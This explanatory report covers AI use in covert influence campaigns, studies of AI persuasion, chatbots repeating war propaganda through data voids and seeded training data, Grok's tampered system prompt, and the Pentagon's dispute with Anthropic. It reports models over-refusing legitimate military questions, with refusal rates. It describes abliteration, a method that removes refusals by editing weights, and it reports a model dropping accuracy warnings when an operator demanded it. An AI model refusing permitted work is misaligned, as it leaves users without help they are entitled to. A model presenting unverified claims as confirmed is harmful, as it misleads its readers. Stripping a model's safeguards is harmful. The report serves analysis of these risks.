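AI sometimes fails an operator because it is working as its developer intended. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and it refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The wider Chinese effort also ran models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on its own computers, where no foreign company could refuse a request or ban an account.

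Operators can embarrass themselves by posting an AI model's refusal without reading it. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) describes a Russian network that did this on Telegram. The network posted a comment in which the model explained that, as an AI language model, it could not take on the role of a 57-year-old Jewish man named Ethan Goldstein. In the same year, the security company Recorded Future found articles on Russian-linked news sites that still contained traces of the prompt, including an instruction to be cynical about NATO and the American government.

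Attempts to hide AI's involvement can also backfire. Many readers take frequent em dashes as a sign of machine-written text, so the operator behind the Godsin articles sometimes told ChatGPT to avoid them. Someone removed the dashes from one article before a Ghanaian website published it, which left a sentence garbled.

Cultural errors also persist, though the clearest examples did not come from ChatGPT. The Russian campaign of August 2026 promoted a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute, whose website referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, after the colours of its three parties, and a machine translator had probably left *svetofor*, the Russian word for traffic light, untranslated. The Chinese campaign against Takaichi started with a clumsy Japanese hashtag and seems to have replaced it some weeks later with a more idiomatic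 one. Current language models make such mistakes less often than older translation software, so clumsy wording is becoming a less useful clue for investigators.

There appears to be no public case of a model's invented fact damaging the campaign that ordered the text. This is weak evidence that it never happens, because a propagandist may not notice or mind a false detail. In a case linked to Russian state media, by contrast, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the operator told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

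Olejnik found that the artificial personas were so consistent across discussions that this could give them away, since real people change their tone and sometimes contradict themselves. No documented campaign seems to have been caught this way. Investigators connected LKM's sites through their shared hosting, and several of the fake African and Argentine news outlets through the countries from which people managed their Facebook pages.

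There is also no known case of agents drifting away from a campaign's message. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that a large group of agents might develop its own norms and abandon the limits its designers had set. Drift could also arise more simply, through specification gaming. If operators rewarded agents for attracting replies, the agents might learn to start arguments about football, which would earn the reward without promoting the campaign's message. Olejnik's experiment suggests a milder form of drift. When the models had to answer a counter-argument, their replies followed the persona's ideology more strongly and were more often extreme. A persona meant to win over undecided voters by being friendly and moderate might therefore put them off.

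The best-documented failure involves operators' reports on their own work. The Dark Clark group asked ChatGPT to find incidents in Latin America that it could take credit for, even if it had not been involved. Internal reports by the Iranian group behind the invented journalists appeared to inflate its results with misleading calculations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. Both groups wanted this output, but whoever was paying them presumably did not. A government that relies on such reports may keep funding a campaign that persuades nobody. Dark Clark's reports also gave OpenAI a detailed account of the operation, including activity that involved no AI.

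### How well language models persuade

Reading AI-written propaganda changes people's answers in surveys. In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested this on 8,221 Americans, using real articles from covert Russian and Iranian campaigns and imitations by GPT-3, a model from 2020. The propaganda's main claims won agreement from 24 percent of people who read no article, 47 percent of those who read an original and 44 percent of those who read an imitation. Even this old model was almost as persuasive as the professionals, and it required a fraction of the labour.

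AI is more persuasive in conversation than through a fixed text. In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain talk to 19 language models about 707 political issues. Talking to a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message that a model had written. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point. Training a model specifically to persuade and changing its instructions mattered much more, increasing its persuasiveness by up to 51 percent and 27 percent respectively. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence.

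The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Methods that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate. The researchers estimated that a model with the most persuasive combination of settings would shift opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

This does not show that the falsehoods themselves persuaded people. A model made to supply more and more facts may run out of accurate ones and continue with plausible claims. In one of the training methods, a second model also predicted which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and the system sent that one. This selection did not take truth into account, just as a reward for finishing a task did not take into account the limits on Claude's methods. An operator who orders a persuasive campaign based on true but one-sided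 facts could therefore get a persuasive one full of errors, which opponents could expose.

Results with real candidates are more modest. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), 2,306 Americans talked to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters about four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. The corresponding effects were around ten points in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118). The American effect was probably smaller because voters there had already heard most of the arguments.

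All these participants were paid to take part and gave the message their attention. Most also knew, or could guess, that they were in a study. An influence campaign has to reach people who are looking at something else.

### The audiences that campaigns reach

OpenAI and Anthropic both grade influence campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations, devised in 2020. The scale runs from one to six and measures how far material spreads, but not whether anyone believes it. A category one campaign stays within a single community on one platform. In category four, mainstream media have carried the campaign's material. In category five, public figures have responded to it or repeated it, and in category six, it has led to a change of policy or a call for violence.

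| Campaign | Apparent origin | Main output | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs" | China | Comments and cartoons | 1 |
| LKM Company | France, commercial | Fake news sites | 2 |
| "Bogus Bylines", comments | Iran | Social media comments | 2 |
| International Burke Institute | Russia | Posts promoting a fake think tank | 3 |
| Rybar network | Russia | Posts on X and Telegram | 3 |
| "Manuel Godsin" | Russia | Articles in African media | 4 |
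| "Bogus Bylines", articles | Iran | Articles by invented journalists | 4 |
| Radio Lengo Songo | Russia | Daily radio broadcasts | 4 |
| "Dark Clark" | Russia | Fake research centre, forgeries | 5 |

The campaigns in the top half of the table relied mainly on their own accounts and websites, while those in categories four and five reached the existing audience of a newspaper or radio station. The two Iranian rows make the best comparison because the same operators used the same AI for both comments and articles. Only the articles reached a wider public, so the writing does not explain the comments' limited reach.

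A similar pattern appears in seven tweets that ChatGPT wrote from a single prompt by Rybar, a pro-Russian network with 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. OpenAI found six of the tweets, each on a different account. The most viewed had over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 on an account with 827. The difference in followers explains most of the gap, though the larger account also got about three and a half times as many views per follower.

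These numbers can be combined with the experiments in a rough calculation:

people persuaded = views × share who read properly × share of readers persuaded

If 2 percent of viewers read a post and follow its link, and the article persuades a fifth of them, the tweet with 150,000 views would persuade 600 people and the one with 57 views would probably persuade nobody. Doubling the article's persuasiveness would double the first figure and leave the second at about zero. Most exposed campaigns have small audiences, like the second tweet. The videos attacking Takaichi had at most four views each on the YouTube channel that OpenAI examined.

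Earlier influence campaigns also had small audiences. During Russia's operation on Twitter in 2016, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. *Unheard Voice* (2022), a report by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, found that the average tweet from a covert pro-Western campaign received about half a like. Some of the campaign's fake accounts already used computer-generated faces.

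The record may understate the reach of AI-assisted campaigns, because AI companies can shut some down before they find an audience, and the most careful operators may never be caught. Journalists close to a campaign can miss it too. In Global Voices' *Anthropic exposes AI operation that DRC journalists never knew existed* (2026), Hobab Watukalusu, a fact-checker in Kinshasa, said his team had not recognised the full extent of LKM's network before Anthropic exposed it. A campaign can also matter without persuading many people. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues point out that Russia's aims in 2016 included spreading distrust, which a survey of opinions on particular issues might not detect.

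Dark Clark shows how a few well-placed deceptions can spread. Its operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed many Poles. A Peruvian outlet reported on one event, and a Polish news report followed. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. Generating fake material with AI was a minority of the group's work. The deception depended mainly on schools believing a false identity.

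Conversation could change this balance, because an agent that talks to people one at a time doesn't need a large following. A thousand accounts that each held ten conversations a day would reach 10,000 people daily, if strangers agreed to talk to them for as long as paid participants do. Olejnik notes that Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model small enough to run on a home computer to match or exceed GPT-4o's persuasiveness in several settings. No exposed campaign has held persuasive conversations on close to this scale. The nearest documented case is the cloned activist's account in Iran, which didn't need to find willing strangers because it wrote to people who already trusted the activist.

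## Public chatbots that repeat wartime propaganda

Many people trust chatbots, and a state can exploit that trust without access to the companies that run them, by publishing text that a chatbot's language model learns from or finds on the web. If the chatbot then repeats the state's false claim to someone asking for the news, that may serve the state, but neither the user nor the developer wanted it.

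### Propaganda in the training data

Language models learn from web pages, some of which are propaganda. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) compared Chinese state media with CulturaX, a public collection of training text. About 3.1 million of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, or 1.64 percent, contained passages that matched state media. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent.

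The researchers then trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on more of this material. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in nearly 80 percent of comparisons when asked in Chinese about Chinese politics. With no effect, the figure would be about 50 percent. Nine annotators also compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and rated the Chinese answers as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75 percent of comparisons. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders cannot confirm the cause, but the Llama experiment makes state media a convincing explanation.

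Chinese officials wrote this material for Chinese readers. They probably did not intend it to affect foreign chatbots, at least at first, and the developers probably did not either.

The Pravda network looks more deliberate. It copies claims from Russian state media and Telegram channels onto nearly 300 sites that pose as news outlets. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports that the network published 6.3 million articles in 2025, up from 3.6 million in 2024. Few people read them. Researchers from the American Sunlight Project call this "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. The term means seeding text so that large language models (LLMs) will repeat it. But the low readership doesn't prove that chatbots are the target, because a propaganda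 office that rewards its staff for volume would also produce millions of unread articles.

No one has shown that these articles changed what a commercial model learned. The Czech report *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, from Centrum.cz, cites a finding that 250 documents are enough to plant information in a model of any size. In the experiment behind that finding, researchers trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Getting a model to give an answer that thousands of other documents contradict is probably much harder.

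### How a false claim gets in through a web search

Most chatbots now search the web, which gives propaganda a faster route because nobody has to wait for the next model. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a report from the Global Disinformation Index, includes the question "Did Russia take control of Volnoye in Ukraine?" A chatbot would handle it roughly like this:

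1. The event is newer than the model's training data, so the model writes a search query, perhaps "Volnoye Russia control".
2. A search engine looks for matching pages. Russian state media had reported on 19 July 2026 that the army had "liberated" the village. Mainstream outlets had not covered this because, GDI says, it had not happened.
3. The chatbot's software copies text from the pages into the model's input, next to the question.
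4. The model writes its answer. Since the pages about the village contain the claim, words that repeat it become much more likely.
5. The software may add links to the pages.

A question like this falls into a data void, a subject on which few reliable pages exist. The spelling may also have made those pages harder to find. Volnoye is the Russian form of the name, and Ukrainian sources would probably write Vilne, so a search for one spelling could miss pages that use the other.

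GDI asked Mistral Large, a French model, this question eight times. It variously reported finding no evidence for the claim, repeated it with a warning, attributed it to the Russian defence ministry without comment, and presented it as fact. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it could find no independent confirmation. A chatbot that finds only propaganda can therefore still give a useful answer if it tells the user that.

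It takes very little text to fill a data void. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published one page on each of 56 subjects with such a void, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The page appeared in the response in 31 percent of conditions. Only about 27 percent of the answers that cited or used it carried a warning, and sceptical questions helped only slightly. However, the experiment assumed that the user was already asking about the planted subject. A propagandist has to get people to ask, and so faces the same difficulty reaching people that limits most influence campaigns.

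### Why audits of the Pravda network disagree

The best-known figure comes from NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites. Its March 2025 report, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network 33 percent of the time. NewsGuard tested 15 claims with three styles of prompt, collecting 450 responses. The chatbots debunked the claim in 48 percent of responses and gave no answer in 18 percent, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries*. Six of the ten repeated as fact the false claim that President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, in Ukraine.

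Academic researchers got a much lower figure on 22 April 2025. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, from Manchester and from Bern, with four runs of each chatbot in each city:

13 questions × 4 chatbots × 2 cities × 4 runs = 416 answers

Only 21 answers (5 percent) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8 percent) referred to a Pravda site, and only four of those used the link to support a falsehood. All 34 were responses to narrow questions, and none came from the three questions about widely debunked claims. The researchers concluded that data voids explained the results better than grooming did.

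Much of the gap between 33 and 5 percent comes from the prompts. NewsGuard's usual method asks about each claim once neutrally, once as if it were true, and once as a propagandist who wants help spreading it. A chatbot that complies with the third request can be misused, but it has not misled anyone who only wanted the news. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts and for counting some claims as repeated when the chatbot had flagged them as disinformation.

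The choice of chatbots also matters. The academic study tested four products from large companies, whereas NewsGuard also includes products from smaller companies such as Mistral, whose chatbot repeated false claims in about 37 percent of answers in a later audit. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells AI companies data for blocking false claims. The academic study's 416 answers came from only 13 questions, each answered 32 times, so a few badly handled questions could account for all 21 failures, and a different set of 13 might have given quite a different rate.

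The data-void explanation is persuasive for the questions the researchers asked, but it doesn't rule out deliberate seeding. They expected successful grooming to affect all kinds of prompts. That would be a good test for changes to a model's training, but pages planted for chatbots to find would have the most effect on the narrow questions where Pravda links appeared. An article on Ridl, a site about Russian politics, reasonably argues that the two sets of findings are compatible.

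Later work also found few Pravda links. In *Talking points*, written for the London research group ISD, Maristany de las Casas (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek with 300 queries in five languages. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 18 percent of answers overall. The rate was 11 percent for neutral questions, 18 percent for biased ones and 24 percent for those demanding material to support a pro-Russian view. Only two links led to the Pravda network. A chatbot can cite a source without endorsing its claim, so these figures aren't comparable with NewsGuard's.

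### Measurements from 2026

NewsGuard's regular audits cover false news claims in general, not only those from states. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the repetition rate rose from 18 to 35 percent, while refusals fell from 31 percent to zero, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Excluding refusals makes the rise less dramatic:

August 2024: 18 ÷ (100 − 31) ≈ 26 percent of the questions answered
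August 2025: 35 ÷ 100 = 35 percent

By January 2026 the rate was just over 28 percent, as NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports.

Tests of how chatbots handle state propaganda again gave very different results in 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard in which six chatbots answered 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. Half of the questions were neutral and half assumed that the claim was true. The chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both.

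The British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group that the EU and the United States have sanctioned. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 Mini cited the group to support a claim that Ukraine was processing dead soldiers into meat.

| Test | Models | Questions about | Result |
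|---|---|---|---|
| Marchl and colleagues, April | Claude, free version | 20 Russian and pro-Iranian claims, as typical users would ask | False claim repeated in 7 of 40 answers |
| NPR, July | Six chatbots | 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims | About three quarters of answers debunked the claim |
| Demos, published in July | Five models | 50 claims from one Russian operation | 16.6% served the operation; 30.9% did not disclose the source's status |
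| GDI, published in October | Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral Large | Claims in data voids | Claim repeated in 70% and 71% of answers |

GDI's figures are so high partly because it chose only data voids, and partly because it counted every repetition, even one with a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 percent of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral did so in 48 percent. As shares of all 128 answers from each model, these come to:

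Claude: 0.70 × 0.28 ≈ 20 percent
Mistral: 0.71 × 0.48 ≈ 34 percent

These rates are close to those in other audits, even though the questions were harder. The claims GDI tested were "contested or false", and a contested battlefield report may turn out to be true, so a chatbot that repeats one and cites its source has not always made an error.

In the April audit, Claude repeated three Russian falsehoods in 20 answers and cited Russian state-affiliated media each time. That is a citation rate of 15 percent, compared with 4 percent in seven earlier audits. If the true rate were still 4 percent, three or more cases in 20 would occur by chance about one time in 23, so Claude's performance probably got worse, but how much worse is very uncertain.

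These tests do not measure how often ordinary users receive propaganda, because the researchers chose the questions. If one in 100 of a person's questions fell into a data void, and the chatbot presented a false claim as fact in a third of those cases, the person would be misled about once in 300 questions. 24 Канал's Ukrainian report *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою* offers some evidence from real use. Chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to sanctioned or pro-Kremlin sites in the last quarter of 2025. They accounted for a tiny share of traffic to RT, Russia's main foreign broadcaster, but Claude alone supplied almost 10 percent of referrals to one Pravda site. The count excludes people who read a chatbot's answer without clicking a link.

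### Checking photographs and claims during a war

People also ask chatbots whether a wartime photograph is genuine. A model that accepts pictures generates a likely description of the photograph, but it has no record of where the photograph first appeared. A reverse image search is better suited to this because it looks for earlier copies. Without such a search, a model may mistake a new picture for an older, more famous one.

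In August 2025, users of X asked Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, about an AFP photograph of Mariam Dawwas, a malnourished nine-year-old girl in Gaza. Grok said the picture showed another girl, in Yemen in 2018. Mistral's chatbot also placed it in Yemen. Errors like these can do as much harm as believing a fake, because they give people a reason to dismiss real evidence.

Two months earlier, during the war between Israel and Iran, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) studied about 130,000 posts involving Grok. Grok called an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport real in some replies and fake in others, sometimes switching within a minute, and placed the airport in different cities. In January 2026, NewsGuard tested three chatbots on videos made with OpenAI's Sora whose watermarks had been removed. Grok failed to recognise them as AI-generated in 95 percent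 of tests, ChatGPT in 92.5 percent and Gemini in 78 percent. The test was not specific to war, but it suggests that these chatbots are unreliable for authenticating combat footage.

Chatbots do better with written claims that journalists have already checked. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, NPR asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it, and all of them rejected the premise. They did worse with a fake video that carried the logo of the French magazine Le Point and claimed that 20,000 wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally. Claude cited a Pravda site as evidence that the magazine had reported this. Meta AI also attributed the report to Le Point, and its answer raised doubts only in the sixth paragraph, where many readers would miss them.

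Claude repeated false claims in four of 20 answers to typical questions about the 2026 Iran war. In one, it cited the state-controlled Tehran Times for the claim that China had announced oil deals with Gulf states in yuan. False claims about a war can also come from established news outlets, not only from data voids or state media. In June 2025, The Telegraph in Britain and an Australian news site carried a false claim about Chinese transport planes flying to Iran, although the airline, Cargolux, said that none of its flights had entered Iranian airspace. A chatbot that prefers established newspapers would have found the claim in one of its preferred sources.

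### Grok's changed instructions

Grok's most notorious answers had a different cause. On 14 May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Its developer, Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, instructing it to give a particular response on a political topic. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that developers place in front of every conversation. xAI promised to publish its prompts and add checks on changes to them.

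If that account is true, the person who changed the prompt wanted Grok to take that position, but the company did not. Grok followed the instruction, but also applied it to conversations about baseball and other subjects where probably nobody wanted it. The company did not name the person. Musk, the company's owner, had made similar claims about South Africa, so outsiders had some reason to wonder whether the change went against his wishes or only the company's procedures.

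In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours. It identified instructions for Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was answering, which meant answering extremist posts in an extremist tone. xAI wanted Grok to be blunt but almost certainly did not intend it to praise Hitler. This resembles specification gaming in that the instructions left out a limit their writers took for granted, although Grok was following a prompt, not seeking a reward.

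That month, users also noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions when asked which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. xAI explained that the model had no opinion of its own, so it looked for what the company or its owner might say. Such behaviour can favour the owner's views even if no one ordered it. xAI changed the model's instructions to prevent it.

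An outsider can't tell from the answers alone whether a secret instruction or a bad source caused them, since either can produce the same sentence. A dated history of the system prompt would help, as would running the same questions with the old and new versions. If the extremist answers appear only with the new version, the instruction caused them. Only internal messages and test results could show whether the instruction's author expected those answers. Published prompts are incomplete evidence if other code adds instructions before the prompt reaches the model.

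In an audit of six models, reported in 24 Канал's *Заставляют врать о войне*, the Ukrainian analyst Ihor Samokhodskyi recorded Alice, the chatbot of the Russian company Yandex, generating an answer that held Russian troops responsible for the massacre in Bucha and then replacing it with a refusal. Removing an accurate answer in a separate step is good evidence of deliberate censorship. Alice also repeated Kremlin narratives in 86 percent of its Russian-language answers. Chinese chatbots failed to debunk 53 percent of pro-China falsehoods, compared with 24 percent for Western chatbots, in an audit by Lin and Blachez (2026), reported in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*. The main reason was that Chinese chatbots often decline questions that Beijing considers sensitive. These refusals are probably intended, even if a foreign user would regard them as a fault.

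### The developers' replies and fixes

Developers have objected to several of the tests. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that Demos had used a model, since retired, that was available only to developers and not in ChatGPT. Mistral also distinguished the raw model in the study from its finished product, which has more safeguards. This is a fair reason not to treat the results as a measure of what the public sees, though other companies build their own products on raw models. Google called NPR's questions "rare" and said many of the supposed failures offered useful context and links. Anthropic said Claude is designed to note when claims are disputed.

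Some fixes cover only the cases that testers reported. Microsoft's search engine no longer produces an AI summary for the queries that failed in NPR's test, but each new falsehood would need its own correction. Filtering the training data is more general. The developers of TildeOpen, a language model for European languages, removed the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from its training text, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). Such filtering doesn't affect pages that a chatbot later finds through search.

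Blocking sites in search has had disappointing results. The Decoder reports that after Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025, it cited the network's posts on the Russian social network VK instead. Copilot may not have stopped quoting the sites completely, because it produced almost all the Pravda references in the April study by Alyukov and colleagues. RT also uses mirror sites, which are copies of its website under other names. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) confirmed that one was still accessible in the EU.

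GDI tested a blocklist of 191 sites on Claude. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the blocklist and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 out of 34. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with a May 2025 audit in *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), which found that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the same stories from other unreliable sources.

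According to NPR, the political scientist Morgan Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve chatbots' answers once the articles enter the training data. But journalists can't check every village that a defence ministry says it has captured, so chatbots also need to tell users when all their sources depend on one party to a war. Claude did this for Volnoye, and Mistral did it in some of its eight attempts.

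## When developers and militaries want different behaviour

Suppose an intelligence analyst gives a language model an intercepted message in which two men plan a bombing, and asks how serious the threat is. The request is lawful, but the model declines because its developer trained it not to help with violence. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), court records describe Anthropic's model Claude similarly refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents or intercepted material about violence.

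This refusal is plainly a failure for the analyst, and probably for the developer too, which wanted the model to turn away people planning a bombing but not people trying to stop one. The model learned to avoid the whole subject, much as an image recogniser can learn to detect pale sand instead of launchers. But if the model refused to run a weapon that picks its own targets, the developer might have intended exactly that, and only the military would call it a failure. More training can fix the first kind of refusal, but better engineering won't settle the second, because the developer and the military disagree about what the model should do.

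### Trained refusals, usage policies and contract terms

A trained refusal is part of the model's weights, so it can occur whatever the customer's contract allows. A usage policy lists what a company's customers may and may not do with its product. A contract term binds a particular customer and can adopt, loosen or replace the usage policy. Neither the policy nor the contract changes what the model does, so a customer who breaks a contract term may still get an answer, but risks losing the contract.

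The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains how these layers worked in Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security customers. The commercial Claude has software that monitors for harmful use and can sometimes intervene. In Claude Gov, the monitoring only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The usage policy for the military was looser than the commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that it also allowed weapons development. The policy still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions and could not directly see how the military used the model.

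Other companies have relaxed their public rules on weapons. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy but kept a ban on developing weapons. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons. Models don't reliably follow the remaining rules. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models marked targets in Vals AI's simulated drone attacks, although both companies prohibit this. A model that refuses legitimate work can therefore still carry out prohibited work.

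### How often models refuse military questions

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on legitimate questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces. The worst model refused 98.2 percent of them. The researchers separately counted deflections, which avoid the question without openly refusing it, and found rates from zero to 21.3 percent. A deflection may be worse for a soldier in a hurry, because an open refusal makes it clear that the soldier has to look elsewhere for the answer.

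*ARMOR 2025* (2026) found far fewer refusals. A Qwen model had the highest rate, refusing nine questions, or 1.7 percent, which implies a test of roughly 530 questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku refused six.

The most likely reason for the gap is the choice of questions. The veterans' test covers subjects that safety training discourages, such as violence, terrorism and military technology, while *ARMOR 2025* tests whether models know the rules that soldiers must follow. The few refusals in *ARMOR 2025* tended to be on questions with serious consequences, such as when troops may open fire or how they must treat detainees, so an average over all questions can make refusals look less important than they are. How often a model refuses an ordinary military user depends on what that person asks, so neither figure measures it.

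The researchers behind the veterans' test also removed refusals from a military version of gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. They used a technique called abliteration. While a network processes a request, it produces long lists of numbers, its activations. Abliteration compares the average activations for requests the model refuses with those for requests it answers. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a "refusal direction" *r*, which the software then subtracts:

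new activations = old activations − (old activations · *r*) × *r*

If a model's activations were only two numbers, (3, 4), removing a refusal direction of (1, 0) would leave (0, 4). The first number, which pointed towards refusal, becomes zero, and the second is unchanged. Editing the actual model this way raised the share of questions it answered by 66.5 percentage points and lowered its scores on other military tasks by an average of 2 percent.

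The paper argues that military models should never refuse. Such a model would help an analyst working on an intercepted message, but it would also help plan an attack on a hospital. A fair test would also include unlawful requests and count each one the model grants as an error. Abliteration, which removes refusals by editing a model's weights, requires access to those weights. Anthropic does not publish Claude's, so a customer that wants Claude to behave differently has to negotiate with the company.

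### How the dispute over Claude began

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements worth up to the same amount. That autumn, during talks about adding Claude to the GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses".

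Senior officials say Anthropic first presented 25 pages of restrictions, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times report syndicated in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Months of negotiation reduced these to bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* notes that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The dispute was therefore mainly about who had the authority to rule out these uses.

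The American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 made matters worse. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the capture. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that an executive's questions about an operation made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

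On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's term. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, and pointed out that one threat implied Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

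On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and told the military's contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Government lawyers later conceded that the order to contractors had no basis in statute. Hegseth signed the formal decisions on 3 March, after Michael had described Anthropic as hostile in a memo. The next day Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

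### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The first law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand.

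The technical evidence mattered to this ruling. Michael had warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation, but the company showed with uncontradicted evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has deployed it. The government then cited the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future version instead, while conceding that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

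The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that it covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Hegseth's decision under this law, 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that its "noble intentions" make no difference. In his view, the risk remains even though Anthropic cannot access deployed models, because the military will need new versions, which Anthropic trains. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he considered it reasonable to fear that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

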